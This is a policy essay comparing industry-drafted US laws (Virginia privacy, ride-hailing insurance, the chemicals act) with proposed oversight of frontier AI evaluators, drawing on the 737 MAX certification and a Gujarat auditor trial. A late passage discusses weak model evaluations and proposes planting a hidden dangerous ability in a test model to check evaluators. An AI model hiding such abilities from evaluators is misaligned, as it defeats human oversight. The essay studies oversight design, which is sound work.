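Independent experts wrote the European AI code, and companies had to ask them for changes. In the United States, companies have sometimes supplied the first text of a law, or been accused of doing so. Three examples are old enough to have a track record: Virginia's privacy act of 2021, the ride-hailing insurance laws that spread from 2015, and the federal chemicals act of 2016. For each, this section covers who wrote the first text, how outsiders know, what changed before enactment, and what happened afterwards.

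### Virginia's privacy law

The Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act gives residents the right to see, correct and delete the personal data a company holds about them. They can also opt out of targeted advertising and the sale of their data. A company needs consent before it uses sensitive data, such as a health diagnosis or a precise location. The act covers businesses that handle the data of at least 100,000 Virginians a year, or 25,000 if they earn more than half their revenue from selling data. Residents can't sue under the act, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and the attorney general must first give a company 30 days to fix the problem.

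Amazon wrote the Virginia privacy bill, according to Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections*, a 2021 investigation that drew on the company's confidential documents. Before that, Amazon had increased its political donations in the state tenfold over four or five years (versions of the story differ). The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* cites an earlier report by the news site Protocol that Amazon was the original author and Microsoft contributed. The evidence that Amazon wrote the bill is good, although lobbyists have some reason to exaggerate their role when they report successes to their managers.

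Amazon borrowed much of the act's structure from the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that had repeatedly failed in the company's home state. The act's distinction between "controllers" and "processors" of data comes from European law.

There is much less evidence about what changed before the bill became law. It went from introduction to the governor's signature in under two months, which left opponents little time to organise. Outsiders don't have Amazon's draft to compare with the act, so they can't tell whether legislators won any concessions from the company.

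The text then spread quickly. In April 2021 The Markup identified 14 states with privacy bills that used the same framework as Virginia's or a weaker one. Between 2018 and 2025, 44 states considered a general privacy law and 19 passed one, according to *Georgia’s consumer privacy bill gets a failing grade* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. EPIC grades these laws with the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, and in 2024 they reported that every state law except California's closely followed the Virginia model, according to The Record.

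In January 2025 the two groups gave eight of the 19 laws an F and none an A. Their count of Fs had risen to nine by June, when LexisNexis (2025) published the grade for each state:

| Grade | States |
| --- | --- |
| B+ | California |
| B− | Maryland |
| C+ | Colorado |
| C | New Jersey |
| C− | Delaware, Minnesota, Oregon |
| D | Connecticut, Montana, New Hampshire |
| F | Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky, Nebraska, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Texas, Utah, Virginia |

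Groups that campaign for stricter laws awarded these grades based on the laws' wording, not on how much data companies collect or how many people have used their new rights. The grades do show that legislators can improve a template. In 2024 the groups described Colorado's law as one of those that followed Virginia's, yet it earned a C+.

One argument for such a law is that Virginians previously had no general right to see or delete their data. Someone who gets a retailer to erase ten years of purchases benefits no matter who drafted the clause. A legislature can also strengthen an act later, and officials learn from enforcing even a weak one. Amazon made a different argument, telling Kirkham and Dastin of Reuters that it wanted one federal law instead of a "patchwork" of state rules, and that the federal law should ban the sale of personal data without consent. That would be stricter than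 Virginia's act, which generally lets a company sell data until the customer objects. But Amazon says it isn't in the business of selling its customers' data, so the ban would cost it less than it would cost a data broker.

The argument against passing a weak law is that it uses up the political demand for a better one. Washington State offers a rough comparison. Its legislature kept rejecting the bill that Virginia's act resembles, largely because of a dispute over whether residents should be able to sue. In 2023 it passed the My Health My Data Act, which covers only health data but lets people sue. The first private lawsuit under it, filed in 2025, was against Amazon. Virginians got broader rights sooner, but only one official can enforce them, so it isn't obvious which state's residents did better. Washington's experience does show that a state without an industry-backed law in 2021 could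 still pass a strong privacy law soon afterwards.

### Ride-hailing insurance

On the last night of 2013, an Uber driver hit a family in a San Francisco crosswalk, killing a young girl, Sophia Liu, and severely injuring her mother and brother. He had the app open but had not accepted a ride. NAIC (2015), the association of state insurance commissioners, used the case to illustrate a gap in drivers' insurance. According to a Texas Legislature bill analysis, most insurers treated driving for an app as commercial work, which standard personal policies exclude. The ride-hailing company's policy might not apply until the driver had accepted a ride, so an injured pedestrian could find that neither policy would pay.

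Colorado, Illinois and California all passed insurance laws for ride-hailing in 2014, according to Tetrault, a lawyer for a trade association of insurers. The industry's own text, the *TNC Insurance Compromise Model Bill*, followed in March 2015. "TNC" stands for "transportation network company", the legal term for a firm like Uber. Uber's announcement, *Introducing the TNC Insurance Compromise Model Bill*, lists nine signatories: Uber, Lyft, four insurers (Allstate, Farmers, State Farm and USAA) and three insurance trade associations.

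The model bill set minimum insurance cover for each stage of a driver's work. While the driver waited for a request, the policy had to pay up to $50,000 for each injured person, $100,000 for each accident and $25,000 for property damage. Once the driver accepted a ride, the minimum rose to $1 million. A pedestrian with $80,000 in hospital bills would therefore be fully covered if the driver had accepted a ride, but $30,000 short if the driver was still waiting for one. Companies also had to warn drivers that their personal policies might not cover them. In return, insurers could exclude ride-hailing from those policies.

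Insurers and ride-hailing companies each wanted the other side to pay for accidents, so each had a reason to read the other's wording closely, a check that Amazon's bill lacked. Pedestrians, drivers, taxi firms and cities did not sign the deal. Chamness (2015), who led one of the trade associations that signed, described it as an exception to the practice of working out national insurance rules through NAIC and NCOIL, a council of state legislators. NCOIL adopted its own model act on the subject four months later and has kept it in force by repeated votes, most recently into 2026 (NCOIL, *Model Act to Regulate Insurance Requirements for Transportation Network Companies*, 2026).

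The laws did address the gaps in coverage that had left families like the Lius exposed. In April 2015, Lloyd's' *The Emerging Regulation of Transportation Network Companies* reported that the model bill and recent state laws were closing those gaps. Vermont became the 49th state with statewide rules for ride-hailing in 2018, according to Theall's *Dear Ms. Councilwoman, "What Can You Do About Uber in the City?"*. That figure counts every state with such rules, whether or not it used the companies' wording.

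Cities lost power over the same period. *Uber State Interference* (2018), by the Partnership for Working Families and NELP, a group that campaigns for workers' rights, found that ride-hailing companies had persuaded the vast majority of states to override local rules. NELP puts the number at 41. These laws vary widely. Texas, Florida and Ohio left cities no control over ride-hailing, according to OnLabor's *Uber's Political Program in the States*. The Economic Policy Institute's *Gig Economy* also lists Illinois as a state that overrides local rules, but the clause it quotes only stops cities from being less restrictive than the state, so it still allows them to set stricter rules.

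In Texas, the state legislature fully overrode a local rule that Austin voters had upheld. The city required fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers. Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a referendum to replace the rule, lost it in May 2016, and stopped operating in the city. A year later the state took over regulation of ride-hailing, without a fingerprint requirement, and both companies came back.

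The companies had a reasonable argument for uniform rules. Uber and Lyft backed Proposition 22, a California ballot measure on app-based drivers. In 2020 campaign spokesman Geoff Vetter said that 58 counties and more than 480 cities could not each set their own requirements, according to Ballotpedia's *Ridesharing preemption conflicts between state and local governments*. A single trip can cross several city limits, and it would make little sense for a passenger's insurance to change at each one. Mobility Lab, which studies transport, accepts that some statewide rules help, such as a California law that lets drivers work with one business licence. But it argues that a state can adopt sensible rules without overriding local ones, which cities need for planning and fair service.

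That seems right, because insurance has to cover a car wherever it goes, while a city can manage traffic outside its own train station without affecting anyone else. The model bill dealt with insurance, so it would be wrong to blame it for all 41 overrides, which came through wider ride-hailing laws that the same companies lobbied for. A legislature could have accepted the insurance terms without overriding its cities' rules.

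### The chemicals bill and its file data

Nearly everyone agreed that the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 had failed. It gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority over industrial chemicals but made that authority very hard to use. Jim Jones, a senior EPA official, told senators in March 2015 that the agency had managed to require tests on only a little more than 200 of the 60,000 chemicals on its original list, and had restricted or banned five (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *Legislative Hearing on the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*, 2015). A court had thrown out most of the agency's 1989 ban on asbestos.

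The bill before the committee that day came from Tom Udall, a Democrat, and David Vitter, a Republican. Udall's office had circulated a draft as a Word document, which Hearst Newspapers obtained. The file's author information pointed to the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main lobbying group, according to The Nation's *Did the Chemical Industry Write Its Own Oversight Legislation?*. At the hearing, Senator Barbara Boxer, the committee's leading Democrat, accused the industry of producing the bill. Claims Journal's *Chemical Regulation Overhaul Bill Faces Opposition in Senate* (2015) reported that Udall's staff answered that the council was one of many groups to suggest changes.

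A year later, Udall (2016) was still rejecting the charge. "The bill authors, including myself, wrote this bill," he told the Senate in *Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Bill*. He said that over more than three years his office had sent drafts to environmental groups, trial lawyers, state officials and the EPA as well as to industry. He also quoted Eric Lipton of the New York Times, who had looked into the allegation and found that environmentalists and many others had submitted drafts with proposed changes. Lipton had found industry drafting before, as one of the two reporters who traced Citigroup's wording in the 2013 banking bill.

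The file data can't settle the dispute. Word records whose copy of the program created a file, but someone else may have written the text. If a lobbyist pasted a Senate draft into a new document, changed two sentences and sent it back, the file would list the lobbyist's employer as its author. If a Senate aide pasted ten pages of industry text into an existing Senate file, the file data would not show it. Only comparing successive drafts could show how much of the wording came from the council.

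The bill's history also makes it unlikely that the council wrote the first draft. The 2015 bill grew out of one that Vitter and Senator Frank Lautenberg, a Democrat who had sought reform for years, introduced in May 2013, shortly before Lautenberg died. In Congressional Record's *TSCA Modernization Act of 2015* (2016), Vitter recalls locking "a small group of staff and experts in a room" to finish it. The aides he names worked for the two senators, but he also thanks six people from the American Chemistry Council by name. The industry was clearly close to the drafting, but the available evidence doesn't show that it wrote the first draft, so "industry-linked" is a fairer description than "industry-drafted".

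The process was also less open than Udall suggested. *Upping the Ante* (Culleen, 2014) describes months of "quiet negotiations" over a closely held draft. The negotiations ended in September 2014, when Boxer released the draft with her own changes marked.

### What the critics won

At the March 2015 hearing, Boxer had aides stand up with a list of more than 450 organisations that opposed the bill. Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, thought it worse than the 1976 act, mainly because it would override state protections. Lautenberg's widow, Bonnie, answered that opponents were "letting the perfect be the enemy of the good". Udall argued that even an imperfect bill would help states with few rules of their own. The EPA estimated that evaluating and regulating one chemical would cost $2.5 million or more, and New Mexico could not afford that for even a small share of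 the 80,000 chemicals on the market.

Nine months later, the bill was "vastly improved", according to Boxer (2015), in *Toxic Substances Control Act*, and in June 2016 she voted for it. The House had passed it by 403 votes to 12. Her speech that day puts the limits on preemption first among the gains:

- State restrictions that existed before April 22, 2016 stay in force.
- When the EPA announces that it will study a chemical, states have up to a year and a half to act before preemption begins.
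- For the first ten chemicals that the EPA reviews, states keep their powers until the agency issues a final rule.
- States can more easily get a waiver to regulate a chemical after the EPA has acted.

Boxer also counted as gains the new priority for asbestos and for chemicals stored near drinking water, and the EPA's power to order tests at the manufacturer's expense. Some of these gains were improvements on the 1976 act but not on the 2015 draft. That draft already made it easier for the EPA to require testing, as did Boxer's own rival bill, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Udall-Vitter TSCA Reform Bill Builds Momentum for Passage*. The changes to preemption are the clearest evidence that opposition altered the bill, but they still fell short of what Boxer wanted. She told the Senate that if she had written the section herself, she would have made the federal standard a minimum and let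 states go further.

She had leverage because the opposing groups were organised, she led her party on the committee that handled the bill, and she had a published alternative to compare it with. She also had time, because the bill took more than a year to pass after the 2015 hearing. All of these conditions were weaker or absent for Virginia's privacy bill.

### Ten years of the chemicals act

In 2024 the EPA used its new powers to ban several uses of chrysotile, the one type of asbestos that American companies still imported. The Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization had opposed the 2015 bill and called its treatment of asbestos a "national travesty". On the act's tenth anniversary, the organization's *Ten Years After TSCA Reform* concluded that the 2024 rule probably would not exist without the reform. That conclusion is stronger evidence coming from an opponent of the 2015 bill than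 it would be from a sponsor, although the bill had changed by 2016.

The American Chemistry Council challenged the ban in court as too broad, while the asbestos group challenged it as too narrow. On November 19, 2026, a federal appeals court dismissed all the challenges because no challenger had shown that the rule harmed it in a way that entitled it to sue. Engelhardt (2026) wrote the opinion in *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*. The ban remains in place, but the court did not decide whether it was lawful.

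But on September 15 the same court struck down the EPA's 2024 restrictions on methylene chloride, a solvent, and the finding of unreasonable risk behind them. The act requires the EPA to support its decisions with "substantial evidence", a harder test than most agencies face, as Bergeson (2026) explains in *The East Fork Decision*. In 2015 McGarity warned that failing to change the standard of court review would keep the industry's lawyers employed for years. The negotiators left that part of the 1976 act largely unchanged, so searching the bill for industry wording would not have revealed this advantage to industry.

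The agency has also fallen further behind the act's deadlines, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). Some of the delay is due to money and political will, which no drafter controls. But the drafters chose to have the EPA's power to collect fees from industry expire after ten years, and the expiry gave the industry an opening to seek changes to the act. In February 2026 Senate Republicans drafted a bill to speed up reviews of new chemicals and exempt some of them, while the American Chemistry Council led the campaign for changes, according to The New Lede's *Senate Republicans draft bill aimed to speed up new chemical reviews* (2026). The council says it wants to "improve, not reopen" the act, and to put recent administrative changes into statute so that a later government can't undo them.

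Romer and Rosenthal warned in 1978 that expiry dates can strengthen whoever writes the renewal. The EPA needs the expiring fees, so defenders of the act might have to accept amendments to keep them. According to Bergeson & Campbell, Udall considers the act's framework sound and now argues against using the renewal to rewrite the act. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thinks the outgoing Congress could still renew the fees but probably won't make deeper changes.

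### How far the comparison reaches

In all three cases, companies accepted a new duty, but the law withheld or limited someone else's power to act. Virginians can't sue under the privacy law, many cities can't regulate ride-hailing, and states have less freedom to restrict chemicals. The preemption clauses in the federal AI bills would also limit states' power. It makes sense to check first whose power a company's draft would limit, since its sponsors will advertise the new duties.

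The chemicals act suggests that organised opposition and time can matter more than who supplied the early wording. This conclusion is tentative because reporters and campaigners made these cases famous for being controversial, and a sensible company draft that became law uneventfully would not be among them. Congress is also slower than a state legislature, whoever writes the bill.

The ride-hailing bargain is the hardest to reproduce for AI. Insurers had money at stake and years of data on crashes, so they could tell whether $50,000 was a serious offer. Nobody has comparable data on catastrophes caused by frontier models, and no other industry with an equal interest in the details negotiates with developers. Google, Anthropic and Meta would all benefit from lighter liability, even though they disagree about regulation.

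The chemicals negotiators could also point to 39 years of failure under the old act, from which they had learned which clauses to fix. California's frontier AI law has been in force for less than a year, and those in New York and Illinois have not taken effect, so both critics and supporters of an AI bill have to argue from predictions. The negotiation that improved the chemicals bill took three years from the first version to the last. Developers would release several generations of AI models during a negotiation that long.

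The case for a weak law as "better than none" changes when the harm is rare and very large. A state that sets its insurance minimum too low will find out from ordinary crashes and can raise it the next year. Virginia can still give its residents the right to sue. But the state AI laws exist to prevent incidents that kill or injure more than 50 people, and a legislature that waits for one to reveal the weaknesses in its law will act too late for those victims. A weak AI law may still be worth passing, particularly if it brings in incident reports that expose its gaps, but its supporters can't count on the slow correction that the older laws allowed.

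## Evaluators chosen and paid by the firms they examine

A legislature that can't wait for a disaster to expose the gaps in its law needs someone to examine models beforehand. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both give this job to private evaluators chosen by the developer, but they differ on who decides whether an evaluator is good enough. That question has had less attention than preemption or the power to block a model, but Mowshowitz points out that the evaluator a company picks would probably be the government's only way to see what happens inside the company.

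### Two ways to admit an evaluator

The FRONTIER Act creates two kinds of outside examiner. Every large developer would hire a compliance auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor would need relevant experience but no licence. Very large developers (about five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*) would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". It would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough for both internal use and release.

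To get a licence, an organisation would send the Commerce Department a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors, and how it would keep its methods up to date. It would also have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose where its money comes from. Commerce would have to revoke the licence if the plan proved misleading, or if the evaluator departed from it significantly or lost its independence. An evaluator would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. This rule would not apply if the evaluator had reported the flaw and the developer had ignored its advice, which gives evaluators a good reason to put problems in writing.

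Anthropic's draft has much less on this point. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Hashim notes that they could certify their own fitness for the work. Anthropic had been open to more than this. The framework it published in June names "evaluator licensing" as a function that Congress might take over from the states.

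| | FRONTIER Act: licensed evaluator | FRONTIER Act: compliance auditor | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who admits evaluators? | Commerce, by licence | Nobody | Evaluators register and certify themselves |
| Who chooses one? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | Not stated, presumably the developer | The developer, but not according to the result | The developer may, but not according to the result |
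| Who hears the findings? | Commerce and the developer at the same time, at least every six months | The developer, which then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy | Commerce, within 72 hours, if the risk is imminent |

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives bans payment by results for compliance auditors but not for licensed evaluators, whose judgments matter more. The Commerce Department could extend the ban to evaluators in the conflict-of-interest rules it would have to write within 180 days. Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time is a strength of the bill, because the developer can't ask for a softer version before the government sees the first one.

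The bill also shields licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations would take on work in which one mistake could bankrupt them. But an evaluator that was merely careless would risk only its licence, so preventing carelessness would depend heavily on how well Commerce supervises.

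The FRONTIER Act doesn't make it easy to supervise the evaluators. Under the June discussion draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that already tests AI models, would have certified them with a budget of $300 million over three years, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The Act gives that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, but it creates the post in a single line of its definitions and has no section on the new office's budget. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* takes its title from this weakness.

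### What evaluators would compete on

Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that Anthropic's draft did not require auditors to be licensed. He predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (quoted by Hashim). A developer that has to buy an audit but gets no benefit from a strict one will tend to buy the easiest one the law accepts, and if anyone can register as an auditor, someone will offer it.

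Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the idea of licensed verifiers, thinks competition can instead improve testing. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants a market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The government would set the goal and license several organisations, which would compete to find better ways to test for it. Those whose work failed in practice would lose their licences. Fathom says philanthropists fund it and it takes no money from AI companies, so it has no obvious stake in lenient verifiers, although it is defending its own proposal.

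Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who worked on the idea with Fathom, would not simply pay a government office to run the tests. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), she argues that the tests regulators need don't exist yet, and that a licensed market would draw money and talented people into inventing them. In 2023 she proposed a similar "regulatory market" with Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company whose draft now leaves out the licences.

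Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the FRONTIER Act, expects evaluators to build track records and compete on quality. He writes that no developer wants an evaluator known for being slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. But a thorough evaluator may be slow and expensive. The competition King describes could therefore favour less thorough evaluators, which is Bullock's worry, and the licence is the main protection against this.

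The two positions are easier to compare with a little arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that a harsh report loses the evaluator its client, and *B* the value of that client's future business. Let *q* be the chance that somebody exposes a report that was too kind, and *L* what exposure would cost the evaluator. On money alone, the evaluator has a reason to go easy when

*p* × *B* > *q* × *L*

Suppose a harsh report gives an evaluator a 40% chance of losing a client worth $20 million, an expected loss of $8 million. If an unlicensed evaluator would lose $10 million from damage to its reputation when a lenient report is exposed, it gains from leniency unless the chance of exposure is at least 80%. If it would also lose a licence, and with it another $40 million of business, a 16% chance of exposure is enough to remove that gain.

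Licensing therefore helps, as Bullock argues, but only by raising *L*. The developer can still drop a strict evaluator, and nobody is any more likely to notice a lenient one. Fathom's "real-world outcomes" are a weak check on catastrophic risk in particular, because an evaluator could approve badly protected models for years before one of them caused a disaster.

### Boeing employees who acted for the government

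Aviation offers a long record of a regulator relying on people whom the regulated company pays. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every American airliner, and it has let manufacturers' employees do part of the checking for decades. In simplified form, the process works like this:

1. The manufacturer applies for approval, and the FAA settles which safety regulations the design must meet.
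2. The manufacturer writes certification plans that explain how it will show, by test or analysis, that each part of the aircraft complies.
3. The FAA decides which plans its own engineers will check and which it will delegate to the company.
4. On a delegated plan, company engineers do the tests, and other company employees, acting on the FAA's behalf, decide whether the results satisfy the regulations.
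5. The FAA checks the parts it has kept and issues the certificate.

The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, and they dealt directly with its engineers. In 2005 it adopted a system, which Boeing joined in 2009, where the agency approves a unit inside a company and the company's managers choose the unit's members. When Boeing's unit was certifying the 737 MAX, it had about 1,500 people, supervised by an FAA office of about 45.

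The FAA has good reasons to delegate. The manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and the agency told Congress in 2019 that it would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. U.S. airlines also went from February 2009 to April 2018 without a passenger dying in an accident. Better training, maintenance and cockpit technology contributed too, but the record suggests that delegation can work.

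Manufacturers wanted the FAA to delegate more work to them. The New York Times reported in October 2019 that Boeing had lobbied hard for provisions in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 that limited the agency's freedom to take back delegated work, and that some FAA officials had objected to them. Under the law, a company's unit works from a manual that the FAA approves. The agency must delegate every function in the manual in full unless an inspection or investigation later shows that safety requires a limit. The lobbying is well documented, but it doesn't show that industry wrote the first draft of the provisions.

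President Trump signed the act on October 5, 2018. On October 29, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, and on March 10, 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia. The two accidents killed 346 people. The FAA had approved the aircraft in March 2017 under the earlier rules, which gave the agency more freedom to keep work for itself, so the 2018 law cannot have caused the failures in the aircraft's certification.

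In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor led flight software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the software to low-speed flight and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. An international panel of regulators found in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other, and that the agency didn't know enough to assess the system independently.

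The FAA also delegated more of the work as the project advanced, from 28 of 87 certification plans at first to 79 of 91 by November 2016. It did so while a critical system was changing, although an agency can sensibly delegate routine items once it understands a design.

The House transportation committee investigated the pressure on Boeing's unit. Among employees who acted for the FAA and responded to a 2016 company survey, 39% reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, although the FAA's guidance assumed about four. Some employees with delegated authority knew about the slow reaction but did not tell the agency. In January 2020, however, an expert committee appointed by the Department of Transportation called delegation effective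 and advised Congress to improve it rather than dismantle it.

Congress largely took that advice. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each person a company selects for the work and to give them an adviser at the agency. Before it delegates findings about a critical system, the FAA must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. Companies must disclose safety-critical information, and they face penalties if their managers interfere with employees who act for the FAA. But those employees still work for the manufacturer. In February 2024 an expert panel that the act created found that Boeing's reorganised unit still left room for retaliation, for instance through decisions about pay.

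Neither AI text gives firms as much control over their evaluators as aviation does, because an outside evaluator doesn't depend on the developer's managers for promotion. But an evaluator with only one or two large clients would depend on them in a similar way. The 737 MAX also shows how much the regulator's own knowledge matters. The FAA could have kept the work on MCAS instead of delegating it if it had understood what the software did. A new office at Commerce that never tests models itself would struggle to tell which evaluators' reports to doubt.

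### A randomised trial of auditors in Gujarat

The best test of Bullock's argument comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons each year and reports to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when the plant no longer controls the auditor.

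Gujarat's auditors already needed the regulator's approval. Each audit team needed certain degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could keep the same client for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. On paper, these rules were stricter than anything in Anthropic's draft, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't limit how long an auditor can keep a client.

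The audits did not work. Plants shopped around for auditors, who competed on price. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 on average, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary of the trial by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. J-PAL infers that many auditors skipped some of the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely read them.

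The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditor's readings.
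- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

To check how honest audits were under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to a random sample of the plants that still used it. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The gap was widest for particulates, where auditors reported violations at 7% of plants and the engineers found them at 59%. The auditors placed nearly three-quarters of plants just under the limit, where a reading was unlikely to attract attention, but only 19% were actually in that range.

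Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. It had cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of plants in the year before the trial.

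Gujarat's licensing had made *L* fairly large, but *q* was close to zero. The trial lowered *p*, because a plant could not dismiss its auditor, and raised *q* through repeat visits. It introduced all the changes together, so Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each contributed, though they have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. Gujarat's regulator made random assignment of auditors part of its rules in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

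The trial strongly supports Bullock's account of how auditors compete, and it is a reason not to rely on licences to stop them from competing that way. The FRONTIER Act would improve on Gujarat's old system in some ways, since it requires Commerce to examine an evaluator's methods and collect information about its funding. But the developer would still choose the evaluator and presumably pay it, as Gujarat's plants did. The six companies that promised to hire auditors by the end of December 2026 would do the same, and they don't have to choose from a register.

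### What could work for AI models

Central payment would be the easiest of Gujarat's changes to copy, because it doesn't require more evaluators than exist now. Very large developers could pay a fee to Commerce, which would pay the evaluators at a rate high enough for thorough work. The FRONTIER Act already has large developers pay the cost of registering them. On its own, though, central payment would not stop a developer from replacing an evaluator it disliked.

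Random assignment is harder to apply to AI. It worked in Gujarat because any qualified team could measure smoke or wastewater at any plant. Hadfield writes that the strongest independent work on AI comes from a few small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. If only three organisations could evaluate five developers, a random draw would have few candidates and might assign specialists in deceptive behaviour to a model whose main danger was biological. The FRONTIER Act lets an evaluator subcontract parts of an assessment, so Commerce could assign the lead evaluator and let it bring in the missing experts. A simpler rule would let the developer choose its evaluator but forbid it to dismiss that evaluator for two or three years without Commerce's consent.

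Developers' existing relationships with evaluators also complicate assignment. Anthropic has given a METR team "employee-like access" to evaluate its systems. Such access probably produces much better evaluations than a few days with a finished model, and changing evaluators every year would mean repeatedly losing what they had learned. But working so closely with Anthropic's staff could also make METR's staff reluctant to antagonize them. Groups like METR may care less about fees than Gujarat's commercial auditors did, but they depend on access, which a developer can also withdraw. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this pressure by requiring very large developers to give their evaluator access to whatever records, staff and systems it reasonably needs.

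The FRONTIER Act would provide a partial counterpart to the repeat visits by letting Commerce order a second assessment to "reproduce or validate" an evaluator's findings. But Commerce would not have to use this power, and an evaluator that has never seen it used will not worry about it much. Commerce could make the threat credible by announcing that it would recheck a random fifth of all findings, or it could ask CAISI to repeat some of the tests.

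A second evaluator could check less in AI than in Gujarat, where two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers and the law sets the limit. Rechecking an AI evaluation could show whether the first evaluator ran the tests it described and reported the scores correctly, but it could not settle whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is the FRONTIER Act's standard. Honest evaluators will disagree about that, so paying them to agree would mostly encourage them to predict each other's answers.

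Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which the principal secretly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it. This could suit AI better than pollution. Under Commerce's supervision, a developer could train a hidden dangerous ability into a test version of a model and give it to the evaluator along with the real one. If the evaluator missed the ability, Commerce would learn, without waiting for a disaster, that the evaluator had tested carelessly or lacked skill. A clever evaluator might learn to recognise planted flaws, so Commerce would have to vary them.

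Honest reports changed behaviour in Gujarat because the regulator punished the worst polluters. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 14 days to tell its evaluator how it planned to respond to a report, and could be fined for not answering. The bill itself sets no penalty for leaving a reported flaw unfixed, although Commerce's regulations could require corrective action. Emergency orders would apply only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more tools to make companies fix problems earlier. The Gujarat trial suggests that enforcement of this kind matters about as much as the evaluator's independence.

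Licensing also takes time, which is the best argument for something like Anthropic's simple register. Very large developers would not need a licensed evaluator until a year after Commerce had licensed the first one able to take on a client. ARI expects the market to take years to set up, and from 2028 Illinois's audits will need some of the same specialists. A register could start within months, and Commerce could give the organisations on it provisional licences while it examined their methods. Commerce could also start rechecking their findings in the first year, when there would be few enough evaluators for it to afford a large sample.

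## Telling regulatory capture from legitimate expertise

A developer that picks a lenient evaluator weakens the rules in practice. Critics would call this regulatory capture, but people also use that phrase for lobbying, company-written bills and almost any law that a company likes. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve it for cases where an industry deliberately and repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. This definition excludes bad laws passed without industry's help, and it doesn't automatically include bills that a company drafted.

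### How an industry can capture its regulator

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation and that it mainly serves them. In his account, politicians supply favourable rules in return for the industry's votes and campaign money. One of his examples was occupational licensing, which lets people already in a trade keep newcomers out. For AI, the equivalent would be a licence that only the largest developers could afford.

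Companies can also gain control of a rule by supplying too much information, as Wagner (2010) explains in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*. American agencies must consider every comment they receive, and no law requires commenters to be brief. A company with plenty of engineers and lawyers can send so many letters, studies and objections that officials can't keep up and poorer groups drop out. This can happen even when the officials are honest and the company isn't trying to overwhelm anyone.

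Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook, which Kwak (2014) calls cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. According to ProMarket, he identifies three mechanisms: officials more readily accept the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. An official who admires a famous AI researcher, for instance, may trust that person's opinion of a safety rule more than the evidence justifies.

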